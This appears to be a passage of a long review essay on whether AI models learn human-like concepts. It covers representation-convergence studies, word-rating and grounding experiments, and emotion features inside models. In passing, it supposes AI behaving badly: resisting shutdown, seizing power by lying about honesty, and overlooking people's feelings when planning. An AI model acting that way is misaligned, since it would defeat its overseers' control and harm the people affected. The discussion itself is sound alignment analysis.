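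A word can also convey a machine's concept to people. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the responses that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely *not* good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word reflected something about the model's own standard. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for "extremely good" answers and 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones.

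Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, each new word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, although a word for long answers closed only 36%.

They also asked the model what its new words meant. A second model turned the answers into a description of each word, which they put in the prompt in place of the word. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words.

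A description that changes a model's behavior may still not tell a person what that behavior is. The description for wrong answers specified a confused or unhelpful tone, random words and spelling mistakes. It made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, though it did not specify that they should be false. The model also offered "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so the shared effect may reflect related training more than anything general about machines.

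People already had words for nearly all of these concepts. The closest to a machine concept was "likely", meaning a response to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability. The model produced such responses 67% of the time when given the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. So the word gave control over an unfamiliar property, but this doesn't show that anyone came to understand it.

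### Repairing a mismatch in conversation

People seldom settle what a word means before they start work, and instead sort out misunderstandings as they notice them. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes designing AI systems to support this. In the paper's example, someone asks for a poster that will appeal more to a five-year-old. The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted less text and bolder shapes. If the person then asks for something "less childish", the AI might change the wrong thing.

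They suggest that the AI should show which features it treats as relevant, what it is aiming for in each, and how it ranks them. A person can then correct this interpretation directly, for example by adding a missing feature, giving an example, changing the priorities or asking the AI to imagine a child seeing the poster from across a hallway. The same approach could help with the bribe that looked like a gift. If the AI showed that it was judging only whether someone handed over the money willingly, a person could tell it to consider what the giver expected in return.

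Nobody has tested this with users. Subramonyam and colleagues worked out how a conversation might have fixed problems that users had reported with three earlier systems, which were for writing quizzes, making computer art and writing essays. They acknowledge that they don't know whether mismatched concepts caused those problems. They also don't claim that the interpretation an AI displays is the one it actually uses, so a person could correct the displayed interpretation without fixing the real mismatch.

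### Agreement where it counts

Subramonyam and colleagues want concepts to agree well enough for the task. They point out that a small difference over a safety requirement can matter more than a large one over background associations. Carlsmith's similar standard for schmonesty is sensible, because people keep promises to one another without having identical concepts.

But someone has to know where the AI's concepts need to agree with human ones. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this for rogue behaviour, because developers can name many of its important forms in advance, such as resisting shutdown. There is less reason for optimism about betrayal or consent, where the harm may come from a situation nobody thought to list. Conversation helps only if somebody notices a problem, which is easy with a poster and much harder with a bribe hidden in a long series of transactions.

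The lower standard may also be harder to check, because it only requires an AI's concept of honesty to agree with a person's when the AI could seize power by lying. Disagreements about harmless cases don't show whether the AI meets that standard, and nobody can safely create the situation that would settle the question. If the two concepts had to be identical, any disagreement, even about a trivial case, would show that the AI had failed.

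## Do separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts?

Strange concepts are less of a worry if separately trained systems rarely end up with them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. On this view, pictures and sentences are like the shadows, and a network that studies enough of either should learn about the reality behind them.

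Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks arranged pictures more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they measured the nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=10$) between the picture's neighbours in the vision network and its caption's neighbours in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text overlapped more with the vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means that even the best pair shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. The agreement was still real, since two unrelated systems would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a major difference.

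### Why models might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why separately trained networks might arrive at similar representations. Each task a network has to perform rules out some ways of representing the world, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks can form a wider range of representations, so two of them are more likely to both find the best one. Training also favours simple solutions, which makes large networks less likely to settle on complicated ones that differ from each other. These reasons offer some support for Cannell's claim that good solutions collapse to a point, but none of them requires those solutions to use human concepts.

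Huh and colleagues also worked out how convergence would happen in a simplified world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of things that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Under mild conditions, the best it can do is to give each pair the similarity

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

plus a constant. $P(a,b)$ is how often $a$ and $b$ occur together, and $P(a)P(b)$ is how often they would do so by luck. If officials and envelopes each appear in 1% of scenes, and both appear in 0.1%, they occur together ten times as often as luck would produce, and $K=\log 10\approx 2.3$. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and exactly one caption, and that no two events share either. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions learn the same similarities.

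Real pictures and their captions don't carry exactly the same information. A photograph of someone handing an official an envelope could show a bribe or a birthday card. The caption may settle which, but leave out almost everything else in the photograph. Huh and colleagues accepted that models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement. They gave a belief in freedom of speech as an example of something that is easy to write but hard to show in a picture.

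### Larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be much like it, and a vision network and a language model may both match a car with the only other car there. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that the two may reasonably disagree when there are more cars to choose from, because the vision network may pick one photographed from the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car.

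Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. When they compared only the 10 nearest items ($k=10$), the overlap between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When $k$ grew with the collection, always covering the nearest 1% of items, the overlap stayed stable. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so scores on this measure don't always fall towards zero as the collection grows.

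Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found much the same with other pictures. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between vision and language fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell less for pairs of vision networks, and hardly at all for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting points. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest items in a bigger collection are closer and so harder to rank. This is compatible with Koepke's explanation, because two systems with the same representation would agree at every scale.

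### "Persuade" and "manipulate"

An invented example shows how the scale affects the score. A person and a machine each rank six verbs by their similarity to "persuade": "advise", "urge", "swim", "cook", "paint" and "sleep". Someone then adds "inform", "reason with", "manipulate" and "pressure", along with eight verbs unrelated to influencing people. The person now ranks verbs by whether the listener gets honest reasons, and the machine by whether the listener gives in.

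| Verbs to choose from | $k$ | Person's nearest | Machine's nearest | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | advise, urge | advise, urge | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | inform, reason with | manipulate, pressure | 0 |
| 18 | 6 | all six verbs of influence | all six verbs of influence | 1 |

The concepts didn't change when the list grew. The short list had no verbs that could show how they differed. Raising $k$ to 6 restores the perfect score, but only because the neighbourhood then includes verbs for both honest and dishonest influence. Adding a true duplicate, such as "persuaded", would have raised the score instead of lowering it, since both systems would have ranked it first. Koepke and colleagues removed duplicates from their collections for this reason.

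The original test used the nearest ten of 1,024 items, which is about as coarse as the last row of the table. Its results are good evidence that vision networks and language models agree on broad categories. Getting an AI to persuade people without manipulating them requires the kind of agreement shown in the middle row, for which the evidence is much weaker.

Another experiment by Koepke and colleagues complicates this division into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. They used pictures from ImageNet, which are sorted into categories, with captions of up to 500 words, and compared how similar each pair of pictures was in each system. The agreement between vision and language was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision networks. Longer captions stopped helping after 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't explain the whole gap. But within a single category, such as one breed of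 dog, vision and language reached 77–85% of the agreement between two vision networks. They therefore also agree substantially on which pictures within a category are more alike, even though they rarely agree on the very nearest items in a large collection.

Two language models should agree about "manipulate" far more than a language model and a vision network would. Six language models ordered the ImageNet captions within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging if we want different language models to share concepts, but they all read the same captions and may all differ from people in the same way.

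How well vision networks and language models agree also depends on the picture. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, ranked the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures by how much four vision networks disagreed about each. On the pictures with the least disagreement, vision networks and language models agreed up to twice as well as on the others. Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what those pictures have in common.

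### Do stronger models still agree more?

Huh and colleagues predicted that agreement would keep rising as models improved. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models and the original 1,024 pictures. They drew a trend line through the older models and checked whether newer, stronger ones fell on it. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, agreement had levelled off among the newer models, and the line predicted it less accurately than those models' average would have. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by how well models predicted text or chose a plausible continuation of an everyday story, which are tasks closer to what language models are trained to do.

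Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often don't describe the picture. Across 21 language models, the correlation between the models' general knowledge and their agreement with a vision network was 0.46 on the Wikipedia pictures, but 0.66 on pictures with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' content mattered more than their length. Skill at arithmetic problems did not correlate significantly with agreement, perhaps because pictures reveal little about arithmetic.

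These results don't rule out a plateau, because the 21 models include weak ones, and a correlation across the whole range can stay high even if agreement has stopped rising among the strongest few. Stronger language models have generally agreed better with vision networks, but it is unclear whether the newest ones are still getting closer. The best pairs in Herbst's study overlapped by a little over 0.3 on well-described pictures, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

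### Correcting for chance

Large networks can appear similar by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, and that score rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by chance.

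Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the score $\tau$ that luck exceeds only 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, they then convert the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a small model scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.65. The corrected scores are 0.20 and about 0.14, so the large model no longer looks better.

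Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), one measure they used, compares two whole tables of similarities much as a correlation does. The correlation between CKA and the strength of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

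Shi and colleagues found that the correction can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it reversed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family the correlation barely changed. When they compared layers chosen in advance instead of searching for the best pair, larger models still had higher corrected CKA in all four families they studied. But some of these families had only three sizes, and a different way of preparing the vectors reversed the trend in one family. So it remains open whether the overall arrangements are converging.

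### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. The paper therefore uses a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. This is the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links connecting all the items. Stronger models shared more of these links, even after the correction for chance.

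Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the distances to match. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $\tau$ (here a different quantity from Gröger's threshold) sets the tolerance. With $\tau=1$, a link twice as long in one model as in the other counts for half. With $\tau=0.01$, which You and colleagues call moderate, a difference of just 1% cuts the weight to 0.37. Few pairs of separately trained models could pass such a demanding test, so their poor results on it don't rule out a rough agreement about distances.

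The evidence from the trees is also weaker than it seems, because comparing them mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour test with $k=1$. Each tree includes the link from every item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but this overlap did not clearly increase with size.

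How far apart two concepts are matters for a system's values, as does which concepts are closest to each other. In two systems, "manipulate" could be the closest verb to "persuade", yet one system might treat the two verbs as nearly interchangeable and the other might treat them as far apart. The first system would be much more likely to manipulate someone when asked to persuade them.

### Models and brains

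If the world pushes learners towards one representation, it should push brains towards it too. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared AI models with people's brain activity, recorded with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). In 22 of them, researchers gave a person and a model the same material, such as a podcast or part of a Harry Potter book. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the person's brain activity from the model's vectors, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the recordings.

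This test is looser than nearest-neighbour overlap because the formula can stretch some of the model's dimensions and ignore others. A high score therefore shows only that the model contains information related to the brain's activity. The model and the person may still differ in which things they represent as similar.

Larger models usually predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues found that the prediction score rises with the logarithm of a model's size, so each doubling adds about the same amount. But larger models also tend to have longer vectors, which give the prediction formula more inputs. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, and the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

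Better prediction of the next word doesn't fully account for the match between language models and the brain either. López-Cardona and colleagues report that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, came close to the best scores for matching the brain. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but matched the brain hardly any better.

Extra training has mixed effects on how closely models match brain activity. Learning to summarise stories made one set of models more brain-like. Training on instructions raised the match by 6% on average in a study of 25 models, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit once they compared models of equal size. Meek and colleagues found that neither training on moral reasoning nor training directly on brain recordings consistently improved the match. The result for brain recordings is discouraging for Sotala's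 idea of using them to shape an AI's concepts, although Meek's models were small and old by present standards.

López-Cardona and colleagues take the evidence as a whole to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which seems generous. The studies show that language models and brains share something beyond the ability to predict words, but their results conflict on whether making models larger or more general makes them more similar to the brain.

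### Learners with other data

In these results, separately trained models tend to recognise the same broad categories and place some of the same items close together within them, but they don't arrive at one common concept space.

As with word vectors, it is hard to tell whether even this limited agreement comes from the world or from people. A vision network trained without captions still learns from photographs that people chose to take, and people tend to photograph the things they write about. Koepke and colleagues remark that broad agreement is to be expected when internet data overlap. Huh and colleagues write that developers often try to make AI resemble human thinking, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

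The results are therefore weak evidence about an AI that learns from its own sensors and experiments. Huh and colleagues had not seen the same convergence in robotics, which lacks a standard way of representing the world. They also warned that systems built for a single purpose might never converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for systems that learn how actions change the world.

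Koepke and colleagues compare vision and language models to animals with different senses, an idea they take from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A tick and a bat may live in the same wood, but the tick senses warmth and cold while the bat senses echoes. If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is true, a tick with unlimited intelligence would form an excellent model of whatever affects temperature, but it would develop a concept of betrayal only if betrayals affected the warmth it could feel.

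## How far language alone reproduces human concepts

A language model trained only on text senses nothing, but it learns from an enormous number of descriptions of what people see, do and feel. This makes it a good test of how much of a concept language can supply, which is hard to determine by studying people because almost everyone learns from words and senses together. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, call language models a powerful tool for separating the two. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the representations of ungrounded models don't measurably differ from those of grounded ones, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. Researchers have since found both large and small differences, depending on the task.

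### Rating words

Psychologists often ask many people to rate words and publish the averages, which they call norms. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with two sets of English norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on scales such as how good or bad, how exciting and how easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each concept through six senses, including interoception, and through actions with five parts of the body. The two sets share 4,442 words.

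GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro from Google rated the same words as people did, with nearly the same instructions. Asking the models how much they experienced a word through their senses or movements kept producing the reply that they had no body, so Xu, Peng and colleagues asked how much *human beings* experience it. The study therefore tests how well a model predicts people's answers, which a model could do without experiencing anything.

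GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for good and bad and at 0.64 for excitement. Its better results for the body included 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for moving the hand or arm. Individuals differ from the average, so Xu, Peng and colleagues also checked whether a model agreed with one person as well as another person would. Across the four models and seven Glasgow scales, 16 of the 28 comparisons showed no sign that the model did worse than a person. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six were GPT-4's.

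Xu, Peng and colleagues then compared how the models and individual people arranged the words by similarity, using the ratings from one group of scales at a time. For OpenAI's models, the match was about 0.02 worse for the senses than for the Glasgow scales, and about 0.21 worse for movement. For Google's models, it was more than 0.2 worse for both the senses and movement, with no significant difference between the two. They describe a decline from non-bodily scales to the senses to movement, which fits OpenAI's models better than Google's. Even for OpenAI's models, most of the decline comes between the senses and movement.

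Interoception matters most for values because it covers pain and hunger. GPT-4 matched individual people on interoception almost as well as they matched one another, falling short by 0.11 standard deviations. GPT-3.5 fell short by 1.84 and Gemini by 4.06. So the results don't show that a language model must be bad at predicting what people feel inside their bodies.

### Did pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on pictures as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were trained on text alone. If pictures helped, GPT-4 should have improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight. Xu, Peng and colleagues measured that relation by correlating people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine and about zero for taste. Across the 18 scales, this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's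 improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

This is only a correlation. OpenAI and Google also changed other things between their two models, and neither has published enough about the training to separate the effects. GPT-3.5 also had more room to improve on some scales than on others. Its ratings already correlated with people's at 0.90 for how good or bad a word is, but at only 0.71 for how concrete it is, and concreteness is closely related to sight in people's ratings. Isolating the effect of pictures would require training two otherwise identical models, one with pictures and one without.

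The models are also old. Xu, Peng and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and later experiments show that newer models do much better on some of the senses.

### Training on the ratings

If a model lacks people's sense of how words relate to the body, one remedy is to train it on people's ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model further on a particular task) using the Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words, then had it rate 1,572 others. The correlation between its similarity matrix and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

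Some of this improvement went beyond the training task. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.58 on English words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet this version also improved at arranging words by movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. But a version trained on 800 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell barely improved at rating words. It did no better than the original model on 5 of the 11 scales.

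Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on ratings reorganises the model's semantic space, but they measured only its ratings, not its internal states. The multiple-choice training failed, which suggests that what a model learns about the senses in one kind of task may not be available in another. An AI that had learned to rate how painful things are might therefore still overlook pain when planning.

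### Listing what comes to mind

A rating question specifies what the model should consider. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou instead used an open-ended task. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for the first four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. Their instructions gave the example of "sympathy", for which someone might list "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". These illustrate the four categories into which they sorted the answers: things people sense or do, social situations, internal states such as emotions, and verbal associations.

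For each noun, they calculated the share of a model's answers that fell into each category and correlated those shares with the shares in people's answers. This tests whether a model mentions feelings for the same nouns as people do, not only whether it mentions them often enough. If people mentioned feelings for "grief" but not for "theory", and a model did the reverse, its average would match theirs but the correlation would be −1.

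The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, had an average correlation with people of about 0.37. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. They mentioned things people sense or do about as often as people did, but for different nouns. They also agreed with one another much more than with people, which supports the worry that language models may share concepts with each other and all differ from us in the same way.

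Some of the gap could come from the method. Another language model sorted the answers, but when people re-sorted those of three leading models, the scores changed by only 0.014 on average. The nouns came from a study in German, so the comparison was partly between German and English, but an experiment based on English nouns and instructions gave a similar result, with a best score of 0.36 against 0.91 for people. A more serious problem is that the 0.97 for people is the agreement between two groups' averages, while each model's score came from asking it the same thing ten times. One person who answered ten times would probably score lower than a group, so the true gap is likely smaller than it looks, though probably not small.

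Chlapanis and colleagues believe the gap is specific to abstract concepts, because models did better on concrete words in the second experiment. But the gap on concrete words was still large, with the best model scoring 0.53 and people scoring more than 0.9.

### The same models with the scales named

The 21 models also rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion, morality and time, and did much better. These are the correlations with people for seven of them:

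| Model | Listing freely | Rating, all 14 | Senses | Own movement | Internal states | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
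| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 | −0.09 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest of the models at rating nouns, with 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.89 in their main text but at 0.78 in an appendix. The lower figure seems more likely, since their ceilings for individual dimensions range from 0.62 to 0.91. If 0.78 is right, the best model's ratings are close to the human ceiling.

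How well a model rates words hardly affects how human-like its free answers are. Gemma 3 4B rates words far worse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the lists it writes are almost as human-like. Larger models are much better at rating words on the senses, so the shortfall that Xu, Peng and colleagues found there may have largely disappeared, although their study used different nouns and scales. Models still rate words poorly on movement, and larger models aren't reliably better at it.

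The results also cast doubt on the importance of pictures. Qwen3 8B, which takes only text, scored 0.81 on the senses, while Qwen3-VL 8B, which can also take in pictures, scored 0.30. A model can therefore learn to rate sensory words well without pictures. The comparison doesn't show that pictures do harm, because the two models may differ in other ways.

### Looking inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues next checked whether a model's internal states contain the information that its free answers leave out. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's vectors down into a few active "features" out of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing.

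They looked for suitable features in two Gemma models as follows:

1. They collected 426 nouns that people rate as strongly sensory, social or emotional, or as very abstract. For each one, they had another model write ten sentences that end in the noun, like easy riddles.
2. They removed the noun and recorded which features were active just before the Gemma model would have produced it. A feature became a candidate if it was regularly active for at least five nouns of the same kind.
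3. They measured the candidates on the 751 nouns from the rating experiment while the model was responding to requests for properties, and compared each feature's activity with people's ratings.

For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Some features matched people's ratings better than the model's own ratings did. Picking the best of many candidates inflates these correlations, but with 751 nouns, luck alone should rarely produce one much above 0.15. Still, the features were far from exact matches for the dimensions. One that tracked the senses responded mainly to food, and one that tracked social content responded to family relations.

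Chlapanis and colleagues tested whether the features affect what the model writes by holding one at a time at a high value while Gemma 3 4B listed properties. Each time, properties of the matching kind became more common, by 9.4% for internal states and 14.7% for social situations. This shows that the features have some influence, but it doesn't make the model's concepts human-like, because a model could mention feelings more often for every noun, including nouns for which people wouldn't mention them.

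### Concepts from predicting words

In another 2025 study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion about learning from language alone. They studied models trained only to predict the next word. They showed LLaMA3-70B some descriptions, each followed by the word it described. Then they gave it a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded its internal state as it was about to answer "moon". They treated this state as the model's concept of the moon. After 24 examples, the model produced the right word 89% of the time.

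These states fitted human judgements well in several tests:

- The similarities between them correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word embeddings.
- They could place the members of a category along a scale, for example animals by speed. The order correlated with people's ratings at more than 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale.
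- They predicted brain activity in people who were looking at pictures of the objects, even though the model had learned only from text.

The match was worse when people picked the odd one out of three pictured objects. The model's states predicted 52% of their choices, and the most any model could predict was about 68%, because people disagreed with each other. Its predictions were worst when people chose mainly by colour or texture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compare the model to people blind from birth, whose knowledge of colour differs from that of sighted people.

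Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without grounding in the real world. This doesn't necessarily contradict Chlapanis and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues mostly used objects and left abstract concepts to future work. They also gave the model a description each time, which supplied part of the concept. If the description calls the moon "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky", the model doesn't need to recall the moon's shape unprompted. Finally, they examined internal states, whereas listing tests what a model writes. They acknowledge that a model doesn't necessarily draw on these states when it produces ordinary text.

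The results are consistent with each other if models encode a good deal of information about how concepts relate to experience but often don't use it unless a question or description calls for it. This explanation is uncertain because the studies used different words. A better test would examine a model's internal states for the same abstract nouns whose properties it had listed.

### Emotions inside language models

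Models left feelings, among other things, out of their lists, although their internal states do represent emotions. Chlapanis and colleagues cite work by Sofroniew and others (2026) that found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traced six basic emotions to groups of units in other models. Adjusting those units controlled the emotion in a model's writing more accurately than prompting for it did.

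*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal states along a line between joy and anger while it wrote. Three raters, who didn't know which texts were which, all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. The joyful texts stayed fluent, but the angry ones broke down into garbled swearing. Moving the states along this line therefore affects what the model writes, although the breakdown suggests that pushing towards anger disturbed much more than the tone.

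Both experiments concern the emotion a model expresses. For values, it matters more whether the same internal states affect what a model decides, since an actor can give a furious speech without becoming more likely to hit anyone. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) examines this question for models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks. If pushing a model towards sympathy changed its advice about evicting a tenant, and not just the tone of the eviction letter, its concept of sympathy would be affecting its decisions in some of the ways the feeling affects people's.

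### Borrowed grounding

One explanation, much like Clark's and Chalmers's, is that a system with no body can know so much about bodies because it borrows its grounding from the people who wrote its training text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) give a detailed version of this argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They say that language models get around Harnad's symbol grounding problem without solving it.

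In their account, people ground words by perceiving things, handling them and answering to others for what they say. Someone who writes about grasping a rope knows how that feels. Millions of such writers leave patterns in text that reflect how ropes and hands behave, and a model can learn those patterns without touching a rope. In *Language writ large*, Harnad himself suggests that some of the models' apparent understanding may come from constraints built into language at a very large scale.

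Other philosophers argue that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, so a model that learns the right relations has the meaning too. Floridi and colleagues reply that people's concepts get their relations partly from experience and social life, so a copy of the relations alone is only a shadow of the meaning. Their reply seems to settle the matter largely by definition. People also rely on what others tell them, since most of those who know that Paris is the capital of France have not checked it themselves. Floridi and colleagues accept such testimony as a source of grounding for people because it comes from others with a connection to Paris. Unlike a language model, people also have some grounding of their own.

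Models that learn about human experience from text should do best where people write about it a lot. That would explain why they do well on whether things are good or bad and poorly on movement. People often write that they were sad, but seldom describe how their torso moved while they tied their shoes. Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. The fine-tuning results favour the first. After training on the English ratings, which gave GPT-4o-mini more information from people but no body, the correlation between its ratings and people's was at least 0.56 on every scale, including all five for movement.

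Borrowing concepts from text is also inefficient. Xu, Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text that GPT-3 learned from. This inefficiency is less of a problem for grief, which people have written about for thousands of years, than for experiences that are new or that people are ashamed to describe.

### Knowing about a feeling without using it

Suppose a manager asks an AI to plan the closure of a small office. The rating experiments suggest that if she asks how the staff would feel about learning of it from a calendar invitation, the AI can probably predict their anger and humiliation. But the listing experiments give some reason to fear that if she doesn't ask, it will plan for leases and notice periods, overlook the staff's feelings, and send the invitation.

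This would be a serious failure of value transfer. A manager who asks about her staff's feelings has already noticed that those feelings matter. An AI also needs to notice when a feeling is relevant, and a test that names the feeling doesn't check whether it can.

As a simple partial remedy, developers could instruct the AI to consider how everyone affected would feel before it acts, which would make each decision more like a rating task. That should help with anger, fear and other familiar feelings. It would help less with betrayal or consent, because the AI must first recognise that a promise or a threat is involved. An instruction also cannot list considerations that nobody has thought of.

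It is also unclear how much the listing gap affects decisions. A surgeon who hears the word "operation" may think of arteries before she thinks of fear, and still be kind to a frightened patient. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models for the first things that came to mind, not for decisions. The gap is a good reason to test models' decisions, but weak evidence that they would disregard people's feelings. A more direct experiment would give a model the same dilemmas with and without a reminder to consider how people would feel. If the reminder often changed its decisions, the model had information about those feelings but wasn't using it without the reminder.

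## What people and machines with different bodies show

People born blind learn about colour largely as a language model does, from what others say about it. They share most other things with the sighted people around them, including a language, an upbringing and the other senses, so comparing the two groups shows what sight adds to a concept. Researchers have made similar comparisons with people born without arms, left- and right-handed people, and people who cannot feel pain.

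### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of a texture.

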